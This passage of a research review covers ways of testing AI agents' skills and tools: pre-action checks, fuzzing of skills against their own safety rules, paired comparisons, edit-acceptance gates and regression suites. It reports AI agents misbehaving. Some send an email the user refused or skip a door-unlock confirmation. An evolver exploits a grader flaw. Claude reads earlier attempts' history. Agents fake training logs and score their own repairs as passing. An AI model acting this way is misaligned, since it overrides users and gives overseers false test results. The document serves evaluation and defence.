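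The gap between the programs and the agent was wider on longer tasks. On 107 OSWorld-V2 tasks, which take skilled people more than an hour on average, the programs fully succeeded in 17.5% of single runs and the agent in 28.0%. The programs averaged 970 lines, and many of their mistakes came from recalculating values that the agent had read off the screen.

### A check before each action

No set of variants covers every starting state, so Suh and colleagues added a runtime check. Before each action that changes something, a model takes the screen as input and outputs "yes" or "no" on whether the action should go ahead. If the probability of "no" reaches a set threshold, the system blocks the action and can pass the task to an agent or a person.

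To test the check, the researchers ran correct programs from changed starting states, which produced 24 actions that the check should have blocked. The model Qwen3.6-35B let 17 of them through. Qwen3.8-27B let only 6 through, but it interrupted 9% to 25% of correct runs, compared with at most 8% for Qwen3.6-35B. The check needs an explanation of each step, and the programs had almost none, so the researchers used another model to add them.

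This check would not protect the refund program, because it relies on what is visible on the screen, and a direct call to a payment service does not appear there. Suh and colleagues note that such calls need a separate safeguard, such as the preconditions in the refund tool's contract.

### Testing a skill against its own rules

Many skills contain safety rules, such as "always confirm before deleting". A tester can check these without knowing the correct result of any task, because breaking the rule is itself a failure. *No Attack Required* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this by fuzzing, which means running software on many automatically generated inputs to make it fail.

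The system translates each rule into a forbidden path through the trace. For the deletion rule, the path runs from the user's request to a deletion with no confirmation in between. A model then writes ordinary requests and alters them in 16 ways. It might replace a clear "yes" with "My wife already said yes", add time pressure, say "take care of" instead of "delete", or choose an amount just below a limit. The system scores each run by how close it came to the forbidden path and favours the kinds of alteration that score well. A separate model removes requests that amount to an attack, leaving only things an honest user might say.

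Li and colleagues tested 402 skills from the ClawHub marketplace, taking an average of 11 minutes per skill, and found violations in 120 of them (29.9%). They had selected these skills from more than 13,000 because each had explicit safety rules, handled sensitive resources and could change things, so the rate doesn't apply to skills in general. All the runs also used one model, and other models might follow the same rules more or less closely.

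One smart-home skill had a rule requiring confirmation before unlocking a door. Its script asked for confirmation on a command line, where no person could answer, and treated the missing answer as consent. The skill also offered a general command that skipped the confirmation, and the agent used it. In another case, an agent asked a user to approve an email, the user refused, and the agent sent it anyway because the user had supplied the subject and text earlier.

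Inspection would have missed many of these problems. In 46 of the 120 skills, a language model had rated every rule well written. The causes Li and colleagues identified include undefined words such as "confirm", rules that cover one command but not an equivalent one, references to scripts that don't exist, and warnings that come after the instructions they apply to.

The method depends on written rules. If a refund skill says to check the photo first, fuzzing can test whether the claim "my neighbour has already looked at it" persuades the agent to skip the check. Li and colleagues also look for a few general violations, such as unconfirmed deletions, but a tester would have to add the photo rule by hand if the agent had left it out of the skill.

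### Invalid variants and missing changes

A good tool can fail a test because the generated variant is faulty. Naik and colleagues rejected a generated scenario in which a customer asks for the refund status of all returned orders. None of the available functions could list returned orders, so the model that wrote the expected calls skipped that step and filled in four order numbers. An agent could not have known those numbers, so a correct agent would have failed the test. At least two people had to approve each scenario before it entered the benchmark.

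Success checks can also become invalid when a task changes. Of the 332 OSWorld tasks that Suh and colleagues considered, only 93 allowed variants with new values, mainly because many checks compare the result with a stored file. A correct answer to the changed task could never match that file. Removing invalid variants is necessary, but it favours tasks that are easy to grade. Naik and colleagues, for instance, excluded scenarios with several equally good solutions.

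Variants from the model that wrote the tool have the same weakness as the tests it wrote. They would probably vary the order numbers, amounts and dates but leave out vouchers. Models can suggest useful metamorphic relations, but people need to check them. *Multi-Agent Specification-based Metamorphic Testing of FMU-Based Simulations* (2026) cites a study of nine software systems that reached this conclusion about relations written by ChatGPT. Complaints, refund rules and the order system's schema are better sources of ideas than the tool or its traces.

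Current test suites also leave out changes that break tools in practice. Rabanser and colleagues point out that companies move databases and update interfaces, while most benchmarks keep their environments fixed. Gupta lists changed schemas among the faults agents should survive, but tested only timeouts, rate limits and partial responses individually. Suh and colleagues vary the starting state but not the files supplied with the task. Liu and colleagues rename fields, but their requests specify the new format, whereas a real schema migration may come without warning.

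A tester can imitate a migration by changing one thing at a time in a simulated order system. If the "total" field disappears, the refund tool should stop with an error. If the field stays but switches from euros to cents, its value will no longer match the original charge, so the tool should either refund the original charge amount or pay nothing and ask a person for help.

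## Running the same tasks with and without the tool

A tool that passes most of its tests may still be a poor choice, because the agent might have done just as well without it. To check, a tester runs each task once with the tool and once without it, then compares the results task by task. If the tool is a written skill, the second run uses the same agent with the skill removed. If the tool is a program, the agent works out every step itself in the second run. The studies in this section tested written skills or similar instructions.

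Suppose the shop tries its agent on 200 orders, with and without a written refund skill:

| | Correct with the skill | Wrong with the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the skill | 170 | 10 |
| Wrong without the skill | 14 | 6 |

The skill brings 14 gains and 10 regressions. Its net effect is

(gains − regressions) / n = (14 − 10) / 200 = 2%.

This equals the difference between the two success rates, 92% and 90%. Pairing the runs also identifies ten orders that the agent handled correctly without the skill but not with it. If all ten involve vouchers, the developer knows to fix how the skill handles vouchers.

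Pairing usually makes the comparison more precise too, because a difficult order is difficult in both runs. The remaining uncertainty comes from the 24 orders whose result changed. The standard error of the net effect is roughly √(gains + regressions) / n, which is 2.4 percentage points here. The true effect could therefore plausibly be anywhere from −3 to +7 points.

Some of the 24 changes may have nothing to do with the skill. If an agent succeeds on a task half the time with or without the skill, one pair of runs will show a gain a quarter of the time and a regression a quarter of the time. These chance changes cancel out on average in the net effect, but they inflate the counts of both gains and regressions. A tester can estimate how many there are by running the agent without the skill a second time and counting the results that change.

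### SkillGen

*SKILLGEN* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes paired comparison part of writing a skill. In its system, SkillGen, an agent first attempts a set of training tasks without a skill. A second model matches each failed trace with the most similar successful one and notes what the agent did in the successful trace but not in the failed one. A model then writes a skill from these notes and from summaries of the other traces.

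SkillGen then tests the skill on verification tasks, which are 30% of the training tasks and which the agent has also attempted without a skill. The writer receives a summary of the gains, regressions and remaining failures, and revises the skill for up to eight rounds. SkillGen keeps the version with the largest net gain if its gains exceed its regressions by at least two tasks and by at least 5% of the verification tasks. Otherwise, the agent gets no skill.

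On held-out tasks, average accuracy rose for all eight models tested, by 3.27 to 10.08 percentage points. Of 80 combinations of model and test set, 50 improved, 25 stayed the same and 5 got worse. Cases where the gate rejected the skill count as staying the same. One rejected skill would have cut Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy on coding problems from 25.3% to 16.0%.

The gate also accepted some harmful skills. One caused 51 gains and 57 regressions for Llama-3.1-8B on simulated household tasks. Another caused three gains and ten regressions for Mistral-Nemo on 30 chemistry tasks, which cut its accuracy from 43% to 20%. The chemistry benchmark had only 30 training tasks, so a 30% share for verification would be about nine tasks, too few for a reliable decision.

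### Gains and regressions in 5,832 runs

Tank and Nama (2026), in *The Regression Tax*, counted gains and regressions on a larger scale. Their 486 office tasks consisted of 94 questions about US Treasury documents and 392 spreadsheet tasks. Three agent set-ups (MiniMax-M2.7 in OpenCode, GPT-5.4-mini in Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code) attempted every task once without skills and once with each of three skill libraries, for 5,832 runs in total. For each set-up, Anthropic's skill writer, OpenAI's and the researchers' own each produced one library from the same analysis of the agent's failures.

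The 18 comparisons produced 553 gains and 324 regressions, so regressions cancelled 59% of the gains. Every library broke at least two tasks that the agent had solved without it. Sonnet's results on the Treasury questions illustrate why the separate counts are useful:

| Skill writer | Gains | Regressions | Net change in tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10 | 2 | +8 |
| Tank and Nama | 11 | 4 | +7 |
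| OpenAI | 12 | 7 | +5 |

The library with the most gains had the smallest net effect because it also broke the most tasks.

Most of the 18 net effects could be due to chance. Tank and Nama used McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks whose result changed and calculates how often a fair coin would split them at least as unevenly. Five comparisons passed the usual 5% threshold. But even if the libraries had no effect, about one of the 18 comparisons would pass by chance, so they also applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. Only three remained significant, all for Sonnet on the spreadsheet tasks, where the libraries raised its success rate from 70% to 81% or 82%.

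Even these gains may not carry over to new tasks, because the skills were based on the agents' failures on the same benchmark that the researchers then reran.

### Three ways a skill can break a task

Tank and Nama compared traces to find out why the agents, when given skills, failed Treasury questions that they had answered correctly without them. They attributed 59 of the 81 regressions to "grounding displacement", in which the skill's procedure leads the agent to the wrong input. One question asked for the difference between public-works spending in 1934 and 1946. Without skills, the agent subtracted 407 from 549 and correctly answered 142. With a skill for navigating documents, it read the 1934 figure as 949 and answered 542.

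They attributed another 14 to "osmosis", in which a skill affects the agent without being opened. The agent's software keeps a short description of every skill in the model's context, and the description alone may change the answer. Sonnet correctly gave an average customs-duty rate of 37.708% when it had no skills. With each of the three libraries, it answered 38.757%, though it opened no skills. Descriptions in the libraries contained words such as "revised" and "customs", which may have led it to use revised figures.

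In "verification displacement", the agent follows the skill and skips a check it would otherwise have made on its answer. On one question, the agent had to give the absolute size of a percentage change. It answered 4.815 without skills and −4.816 with them. The calculation was right, but the agent didn't notice that an absolute change can't be negative. Tank and Nama classified this case as a grounding error and found only three regressions that involved a lapse in checking, each combined with a grounding error.

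One author assigned all these labels, and each agent attempted each task only once per condition. The single attempts are a particular problem for the evidence on osmosis. Tank and Nama argue that a chance result would not repeat across three libraries, but they compared all three with the same single run without skills. If Sonnet usually answers 38.757% and happened to get the customs question right in that run, the question would count as a regression for every library, even if the descriptions had no effect.

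The Codex agent's results on the spreadsheet tasks suggest that chance could have a large effect. The agent opened a skill in at most 1% of those tasks, yet with each library it had 28 to 30 gains and 23 to 27 regressions. Tank and Nama attribute the gains to the skill descriptions, but two runs of an unchanged agent could produce similar numbers. If chance accounted for 200 gains and 200 regressions across the whole study, 353 gains and 124 regressions would remain, and regressions would cancel 35% of the gains rather than 59%. Tank and Nama recommend testing agents with no library, with descriptions only and with full skills. Running each version several times would separate the effect of the descriptions from chance.

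### Errors in the grader

The spreadsheet grader marked some correct answers as wrong because it recalculated the agents' formulas with software that didn't support every Excel function. In one task, the agent had to list the entries beginning with "PK". It passed without skills, using older functions, but failed with a skill library because it used the newer AGGREGATE function. The grader's software left nine cells empty where Excel would have shown the right entries.

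Tank and Nama used a full spreadsheet program to recalculate 663 failed runs that had formulas in the graded cells. The formulas were correct in 226 of them (34%). Counting these runs as successes raised the success rates of the Codex agent with skills from about 67% to between 78% and 79%. But they corrected only the runs with skills, so the new rates aren't comparable with the uncorrected rate without skills. They labelled 32 of the 243 spreadsheet regressions as grader errors.

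A faulty check harms a paired comparison most when the tool changes the form of the answer, as the library did here. The check then treats the two runs differently, and pairing doesn't remove the error.

### Other models and agent software

How much a skill helps depends on the model and the agent software, and the differences can be very large. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B an 18-word skill that told it to answer in the shortest possible span of text. The skill added 66.2 points on a question-answering benchmark when the agent software was minimal. It added 2.2 points when the software already required short answers and returned errors so the model could try again.

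They also gave GPT-5.6-sol a skill tuned on Qwen3.5-9B, and its score on another question-answering benchmark fell from 62.0% to 13.6%. The right answer still appeared in 74% of its replies, compared with 77% without the skill. But the skill led the model to fill the answer field with a worksheet of extracted facts, which the grader rejected.

### Why the best of many edits looks better than it is

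An agent that improves a skill may propose dozens of edits. In the simplest gate, the developer scores each edited version on a set of selection tasks and keeps it if it beats the best version so far. *SkillOpt* (2026), which edits a single skill document, works this way.

The luck in the best of many scores is called selection bias, the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. It occurs even if every edit is useless. If an optimizer tests k useless edits on n tasks, the best of them will appear to improve the score by roughly

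(σ / √n) × √(2 ln k),

where σ is the standard deviation, across tasks, of the difference between the two versions' scores. The formula treats the edits as independent, which successive edits of one document aren't, so it is only a rough guide.

Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, applied it to a run of SkillOpt on maths problems. With 20 candidates, 50 selection tasks and a σ of 0.24, the best useless edit would appear to gain about 8.3 points. A simulation gave a median of 6.2. SkillOpt's chosen skill gained 6.0 points on the selection tasks, no more than would be expected from luck. It gained 0.4 points on held-out problems.

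GEPA, another optimizer, also gained 6.0 points in selection on the same benchmark, but it fully tested only 3 candidates, on 100 tasks. The formula gives 3.4 points for this case. Most of GEPA's gain carried over to the held-out problems. The same apparent gain is therefore more credible after three attempts than after twenty.

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured the bias in loops where Qwen models rewrote their own short instructions. With 16 selection tasks, the final version's selection score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on 600 held-out tasks. With 256, the difference was 1 to 5 points. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of the proposed changes were real improvements, so many bad candidates reached the gate. Hu and Tang recommend running the first and last versions on 64 tasks not used for selection. This removes the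 bias on average, but a single estimate is still off by about 6 points.

SkillGen's choice among eight versions has the same problem. Ma and colleagues report that the eighth version was on average 3.1 points worse than no skill, while the best version was 8.1 points better. Both figures come from the verification tasks used to pick the best version, so luck explains part of the difference. The results on held-out tasks don't have this bias.

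### The SAGE gate

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, designed a stricter gate to stop both lucky edits and edits that break working tasks. It runs the edited skill and the current one on the same validation tasks. A win, w, is a task that only the edited skill solves, and a loss, l, is a task that only the current skill solves. The developer sets a penalty λ (lambda) of at least 1, which is the number of wins needed to make up for one loss. SAGE accepts an edit only if it meets three conditions:

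- The penalised gain, w − λl, is positive.
- The wins would be unlikely if the edit only broke even.
- The losses are no more than a set share of the tasks that the current skill solves.

The second condition is a statistical test. If a loss costs as much as λ wins, an edit breaks even when wins make up λ/(1+λ) of the tasks whose result changed. That share is one half for λ = 1 and two thirds for λ = 2. The gate calculates the probability that an edit at the break-even point would produce at least w wins:

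p = P(Bin(w + l, λ/(1+λ)) ≥ w).

Bin(m, q) is the number of successes in m independent trials, each with probability q of success. The edit passes if p is below a chosen threshold, such as 0.05. When λ is 1, this is the one-sided version of McNemar's test.

Take an edit with 10 wins and 2 losses. With λ = 1, each of the 12 changed tasks is like a coin toss. Of the 4,096 possible sequences, 79 contain at least 10 wins, so p is about 0.02 and the edit passes. With λ = 2, the probability of a win at the break-even point rises to two thirds and p rises to 0.18. The edit then fails, although its penalised gain is still positive (10 − 2 × 2 = 6). Here are some other cases:

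| Wins | Losses | p with λ = 1 | p with λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.0008 | 0.06 |

A penalty of 2 is strict. An edit with 20 wins and 4 losses narrowly fails, and one with no losses needs eight wins to pass. A high penalty may be appropriate for a refund skill, because a wrong payment does more harm than passing an order to a person. However, most small improvements will then fail the test unless the shop has hundreds of validation tasks.

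Wang and colleagues compared SAGE with SkillOpt's simple gate on five benchmarks with four models, which makes 20 settings. SkillOpt proposed the same number of edits to each gate. The regression rate, the share of already solved tasks that an accepted edit broke, was lower with SAGE in 19 settings and equal in the other. With DeepSeek-V4 on OfficeQA, a benchmark of questions about office documents, the rate fell from 42.8% to 0%, and the final score rose from 32.9 to 45.1. SAGE had the higher final score in all 20 settings, by 8.7 points on average. Comparing results task by task accounted for 6.2 of those points, and the statistical test accounted for the other 2.5.

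The regression rates alone are weak evidence, because a gate that accepted nothing would also have a rate of 0%. The researchers don't report how many edits SAGE accepted, what values they chose for λ and the two thresholds, or how the original skill scored, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from good edits and how much from avoiding bad ones. The statistical guarantee also covers only one comparison. SAGE reuses the same validation tasks for every edit, so over a long run some edits will pass by chance.

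*GRASP* (2026) uses a related gate, which admits a skill only if the regressions it causes stay within a budget. It raised gpt-oss-120b's success rate on the test tasks of a medical benchmark from 40.6% to 88.8%.

Hu and Tang found no such benefit from stricter gates. Their pre-registered study tested a Bayesian gate and one that chooses an edit on half the selection tasks and confirms it on the other half. Neither beat the simple gate over whole runs. This may be because the simple gate becomes stricter after it accepts a version that scored well by luck, since the next edit has to beat that inflated score on the same tasks. Hu and Tang did not test SAGE's combination of a penalty and a cap on losses, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

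### Accepting every edit

Some systems don't test edits. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), which compares ways of updating skills, describes one that saves a revised document as long as it isn't empty and differs from the old one. Huang, Nama and Alzubi argue in *EvoSkill v2* (2026) that accepting every edit can be a sound policy, because an acceptance test with noisy scores also rejects good edits.

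In their system, an agent attempts every training task three times per round. A second agent, the evolver, reads the traces and scores and rewrites the skills. The system keeps each new version without testing it first, but the evolver can see all earlier versions, traces and training scores. A harmful edit should show up in the next round's runs, and the evolver can then undo it. The researchers test the last version on held-out tasks.

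They compared EvoSkill v2 with SkillOpt and SkillBoost, which both gate their edits, on spreadsheet tasks and on customer service for a simulated bank. The optimizers received either detailed feedback on each failure or only a pass or fail. The table gives the number of successful held-out runs:

| Method | Spreadsheets, detailed feedback (of 312) | Spreadsheets, pass or fail (of 312) | Bank, detailed feedback (of 93) | Bank, pass or fail (of 93) |
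|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 81 | 81 | 26 | 26 |
| SkillBoost | 101 | 85 | 36 | 23 |
| SkillOpt | 102 | 107 | 43 | 37 |
| EvoSkill v2 | 126 | 105 | 48 | 41 |

EvoSkill v2 did best in three of the four columns, but something other than its lack of a gate may explain this. Its evolver can run code, remembers the whole process and sees three attempts per task instead of one. With detailed feedback, it could also read the full expected answers to the training tasks. Huang and colleagues did not test a version of their system with a gate.

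They do have direct evidence that the other systems' gates were noisy. With detailed feedback, every rejection by SkillOpt and SkillBoost was decided by two tasks or fewer. Between 4 and 12 of the 57 tasks in each spreadsheet set had mixed results over three attempts with the same skills. The gates ran each task only once, so another set of runs could have reversed any of these rejections.

A cap on regressions can block improvements, as it did on the bank tasks. The current skill had passed 5 of 19 training tasks, and two SkillBoost candidates passed 7 and 9. SkillBoost rejected both because each failed one task that the current skill had passed. Huang and colleagues had set the limit at 5% of the tasks, which is less than one task out of 19.

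They also checked whether choosing the version with the best validation score would have beaten taking the last one. In four of six runs, both methods picked the same version. In the fifth, the last version passed 126 held-out runs and the best-scoring one passed 111. In the sixth, the last version passed one fewer than the best-scoring one. Two differing cases are too few to show which method is better, but they give no reason to prefer the validation score.

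In experiments with Trace2Skill, Jin and colleagues took skills that a validation gate had rejected in favour of a short human-written one and ran them on held-out tasks. On five of six benchmarks, the rejected skill was no better than the human-written one, so rejecting it was usually the right decision. On the sixth, the rejected skill was 11.6 points better.

The best policy depends on who uses the skill while it is changing. If each accepted edit goes straight to the agent that pays customers, a harmful edit does damage before anyone can undo it, so a strict gate like SAGE makes sense. If the agent develops the skill offline, a temporary mistake does no harm, and the developer can accept edits freely and put the effort into one good test before release. That test should include running the same tasks with and without the skill, because a final skill can be worse than none. In the table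 above, this happened with SkillBoost's skill for the bank when SkillBoost had only pass-or-fail feedback.

*SkillSpec* (2026) compares each candidate with the current skill on the same tasks, then commits only edits whose gains repeat over several runs. This should reduce both kinds of mistake, but it requires more runs.

No acceptance rule can make up for a faulty success check. An earlier version of EvoSkill v2 used a grader that read the values stored in a spreadsheet without recalculating them. The evolver found this flaw and wrote a skill with an instruction to repair the formulas' text and never recalculate. Such an edit can produce many wins and few losses, so it could pass SAGE as well.

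### Limiting overfitting while the agent edits

A third option is to change how the agent edits the skill so that it makes fewer bad edits. In *SKILLEVOREG*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first looked at what happens when editing goes on too long. They ran SkillOpt on spreadsheet tasks for eight rounds and tested each version of the skill on two held-out sets, one with workbooks like those in training and one with differently structured workbooks.

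| Version | Familiar workbooks | Different workbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Initial skill | 50.8% | 12.5% |
| After round 4 | 54.2% | 46.7% |
| After round 8 | 61.7% | 37.5% |

After round 4, the skill kept improving on familiar workbooks while getting worse on unfamiliar ones. This is overfitting, and a developer who tested only familiar workbooks would have missed it. By round 8, the skill document was almost 24 times its original length.

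The SkillEvoReg system adds three measures to an existing editor. The first temporarily hides random parts of the skill while the agent works and proposes an edit, so that new instructions depend less on the exact wording of old ones. The second uses a model to merge, rewrite or delete the new instructions when an edit makes the skill much more complex. The model may change only those instructions and closely related passages.

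The third measure is a targeted test, in which a model identifies an assumption the edit may rely on and alters a training task to violate it. If the old skill handles the altered task but the new one doesn't, the system tries to repair the edit. For example, a new refund rule about damaged lamps could be tested on the variant with an intact lamp.

With these measures, the final spreadsheet skill scored 59.3% on held-out tasks and was less than half as long as the one from plain SkillOpt, which scored 47.0%. The first measure alone gave 57.5% and the second alone 55.5%. The targeted test changed nothing in this run, although it led to nine repairs across all the experiments.

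On a set of multiple-choice maths questions, however, the final SkillEvoReg skill scored 30.2% and SkillOpt's 36.4%. In 92 of the 217 questions, the correct option was that a stronger result could be proved. SkillOpt's skill contained repeated advice to choose this option, while SkillEvoReg had merged the repetitions into one rule. Jin and colleagues found a similar shortcut in a skill that Trace2Skill had written for the same benchmark. That skill raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 11.2% to 71.5% on questions with a recurring correct option and lowered it from 52.7% to 43.7% on the rest. Part of SkillOpt's advantage on this benchmark therefore probably wouldn't carry over to other maths questions.

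Nie and colleagues also had agents repeat the learning tasks of *SkillEvolBench*. With ordinary editing, success on the new tasks fell from 31.7% to 29.4%, and with SkillEvoReg it rose to 33.3%, or three more successes in 180 runs. The researchers also produced only one final skill or library for each method and benchmark, so rerunning the editing could give a different result.

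## Regression suites that rerun after every change

A comparison before release shows whether a tool helps at that moment. Later, developers edit the tool, switch to a newer model or change the systems it calls, and any of these changes can break something that used to work. A regression suite is a fixed set of tests that developers rerun after each change.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, separates regression tests from capability tests. Regression tests cover tasks the agent already handles, so nearly all should pass, and a drop in the pass rate means something has broken. Capability tests cover tasks the agent still struggles with, so it should fail many of them at first. Once it passes one reliably, developers can move that test into the regression suite. The guide recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures.

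### What the suite contains

| Kind of test | Example for the refund tool | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Past failure | A jumper in the wrong size must not go down as "damaged in transit" | The courier's complaint |
| Protected success | A customer who paid by card for a broken lamp gets the full price back | The source traces |
| Edge case | A customer who paid half by voucher gets half back on the voucher | A generated variant |
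| Action that must not occur | The photo shows an intact lamp, so the tool pays nothing | The shop's rules |

A suite needs refund requests that should be granted as well as ones that should be refused. Anthropic had to balance its web search tests in the same way, with questions Claude should look up, such as the weather, and questions it should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple.

A pass is good evidence that old faults haven't returned, but it is weak evidence about new kinds of order because developers edit the tool until it passes these tests.

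### When to run it

A tool's regression suite should rerun whenever the tool is edited. *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (Vo, Doshi and Sheinin, 2026) adds changed interfaces, new models and a move to different agent software as triggers. Adding a new tool to the same library should also trigger the suite, because the agent may choose the new tool by mistake or the two tools may interfere with each other.

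A pure program needs retesting when an interface it uses changes, but not when the agent's model changes. A suite that runs against a simulated shop can't detect such a change, because the simulation stays the same when the real order system switches to cents. At least a few tests should call the real system, or a test copy that its owner keeps up to date.

Anthropic's course page *continuous evals in ci* recommends running the suite on a schedule as well as after every change to the agent's skills or configuration. Scheduled runs can catch unannounced changes, such as a provider's update to a model.

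In the page's worked example, an insurer's agent has an instruction file with a line against logging full responses from the claims system. A developer deletes the line to shorten the file, which looks safe because a skill and an automatic check already keep fields tagged as personal out of the logs. In the next test run, the agent logs a whole response. None of the response's fields is tagged, so the insurer's policy script passes, but one free-text field contains a customer's name and phone number. A separate test for logged responses fails and blocks the edit.

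The set-up also hides the tests from the agent by deleting them from the agent's copy of the code, and it grades the work with a copy of the tests saved beforehand. This precaution is sensible, since Anthropic has seen Claude gain an unfair advantage in some internal tests by reading the history left by earlier attempts.

### Thresholds when results vary

A pure program should pass every test, and one failure is enough to block a change. With a written skill, the same test can pass and then fail even though nothing has changed. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares this to "flaky" tests in ordinary software and notes that there is no comprehensive framework for handling it yet.

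Suppose a suite has 50 tests and an unchanged skill passes each one 98% of the time. The probability that it passes all 50 in one run is 0.98^50, or 36%. A gate that requires a perfect score would reject the unchanged skill nearly two times out of three.

The usual remedy is to run each test several times and set a minimum number of passes. Take a test that the skill has passed 90% of the time, and suppose the developer runs it ten times after a change and raises an alarm at six passes or fewer:

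| True success rate after the change | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 90% (no change) | 1% |
| 80% | 12% |
| 60% | 62% |
| 40% | 95% |

Ten runs of a test will usually reveal a collapse in its pass rate but miss a 10-point drop. With 50 such tests, almost half of all suite runs would raise at least one false alarm even if the skill hadn't changed. The developer can reduce false alarms by running each flagged test another ten times and requiring a second alarm. But if a test's pass rate has fallen to 60%, this requirement lowers the chance of catching the fall from 62% to 38%.

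Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, proposes a third verdict, "inconclusive", for cases where the runs so far can't settle the matter. He counts a change as a regression if

p_new < p_base − δ,

where p_base and p_new are the success rates before and after the change, and δ is the largest drop the developer will tolerate. To detect a 10-point drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing it, he calculates about 100 runs per task. That is right if the developer already knows that the old rate was 90%. If both rates have to come from new runs, the standard formula gives about 220 runs of each version.

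Running 50 tasks 100 times each takes 5,000 runs, and Bhardwaj puts the cost at $25,000 to $75,000 for complex agents on leading models. A developer who only wants to detect a fall in the overall success rate can use far fewer runs, for example two per task. In his experiments, stopping as soon as the evidence was clear reduced the number of runs by 78%. Those experiments cost about three cents a run on average, so they are weak evidence about long and expensive tasks.

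Bhardwaj also uses features of the whole trace to compare the agent's behaviour before and after a change. This detected changes with 86% power where pass-or-fail results had none. But a change in behaviour may be harmless or even an improvement, so it is a reason to read the traces rather than reject the edit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests using such comparisons to find the step where a regression began.

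The same guide recommends a "flakiness budget" for each test. A test that passes 85% to 95% of the time is acceptable, while one that passes 40% to 60% of the time needs a redesign. This allowance doesn't make sense for forbidden actions. If the refund skill pays a customer twice in one run out of twenty, the developer should block the change, even though a 95% pass rate is within the budget.

### When the agent repairs the skill during the test

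Anand, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AEVAL*, describe a system built at NVIDIA that tests a skill whenever a developer submits a change to it. One case from their product shows how an agent can hide a fault. A skill failed on its first run because a configuration entry was missing. The agent added the entry, ran the skill again, wrote the success criteria after seeing the corrected output and gave the skill 100%, even though the version the developer had submitted was still broken.

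The researchers call this self-correction bias. An agent that is good at debugging will make almost any repairable skill look sound, so the test measures the agent's ability to fix the skill.

AEVAL installs the changed skill in a clean session and runs it on a task that the developer has stored beside it, with the expected outcome. The agent may still repair the skill as it works, but three rules keep the repairs out of the score:

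- The system writes the success criteria before the agent produces any output.
- A separate grader, which can't change the skill or the output, reads the trace and the results.
- A criterion fails if the agent met it only by repairing the skill.

To test this, the team used an image segmentation skill with deliberately wrong command names, such as "segment_train" instead of "train". The agent hit an error, corrected the name and finished the job, which an ordinary test would have scored as 100%. AEVAL recorded three errors on the first attempt and two repairs, marked the criteria that depended on them as failed, and proposed the correct names to the developer.

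Agents also wrote fake training logs when a computing cluster was unreachable, and graded them as passing. AEVAL now forbids inventing results and treats an unreachable service as a reason to retry the test, not as a defect in the skill. The ban is only an instruction, so an agent could ignore it.

Because users benefit from repairs too, it makes sense to record the results both before and after a repair, but to use the first attempt to decide whether the skill needs fixing. A weaker model may not manage the repair, and an agent that can't save its changes has to make them again in every run.

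AEVAL's grader writes a new list of criteria for each run, which weakens it as a regression suite. In four runs of the same short workflow, the lists had 10 to 13 items, so a fall from 77% to 70% could come from a different list. Two agents from different model families found the same underlying faults, but one marked 41% of its proposed fixes as serious enough to block the change and the other marked 82%. A developer who wants to compare versions should choose one set of criteria and one grader in advance. Anand and colleagues report individual cases and six matched runs, so how often AEVAL catches real defects is still unknown.

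### Checking steps as well as results

Vo and colleagues tested two skills at IBM that divide a company's revenue among its software applications based on the computing resources each application uses. One also calculates costs and productivity. Other skills use the results, so an error would spread to them.

The tests contain placeholders instead of fixed expected values. After each run, a separate script calls the same data services as the skill, calculates the correct figures and fills them in. One test requires a call for every server and date, and the script supplies the list of servers and dates. Fixed values would have gone out of date quickly. In a simulation for the productivity skill, they put at least one figure outside its permitted margin in 80 of 120 runs.

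If a test looks up its expected value in the same faulty source the tool reads, it will accept the tool's error. The expected refund, like the refund tool's postcondition, should therefore rely on the payment service's records. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that data can also change between the run and the lookup.

The suites have 104 checks for the revenue skill and 80 for the productivity skill. They cover the final figures, which functions the agent chose, the arguments it passed, the order of its steps and what it stored. In 175 of 240 runs, all the main final figures were right, but 162 of those runs (93%) failed at least one other check. 164 runs passed a wider set of seven checks on the final state, but 151 of them failed a check on the steps.

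Not all of these failures are defects. In 71 runs, the suite flagged a function outside its permitted list, which was sometimes a harmless utility. Removing that check left the count at 162. Other failures exposed gaps in the instructions, such as what to store when each application's memory use is unknown. The researchers did not grade the failures by severity, so the 93% doesn't show how often the skill did something harmful.

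They also compared two versions of each skill. The shorter version of the revenue skill had 904 words instead of 1,379 and left out a table of functions and many exact requirements for the output. The table shows the average share of checks passed over ten runs:

| Model | Agent software | Longer version | Shorter version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | Claude Code | 94.5% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | Codex | 95.0% | 82.1% |
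| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 96.5% | 86.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Codex | 95.5% | 83.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 95.0% | 88.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Codex | 92.2% | 92.6% |

The final revenue figures were right in all 120 of these runs, so a suite that checked only those figures would have found no difference between the versions. A developer who tested the shorter version only with GPT-5.6-Sol in Claude Code would have approved it, but it failed far more checks in Codex. Technical errors, which were more common in Codex, may explain part of the gap. The study compared fixed set-ups using the interfaces as they were on one day, so it doesn't show how well the tests would work after a real upgrade.

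Anthropic's guide and Google's advice both warn against requiring an exact sequence of calls. A suite can follow both by checking only the steps that matter in themselves, such as the refund tool's photo check.

### How much of a skill the tests exercise

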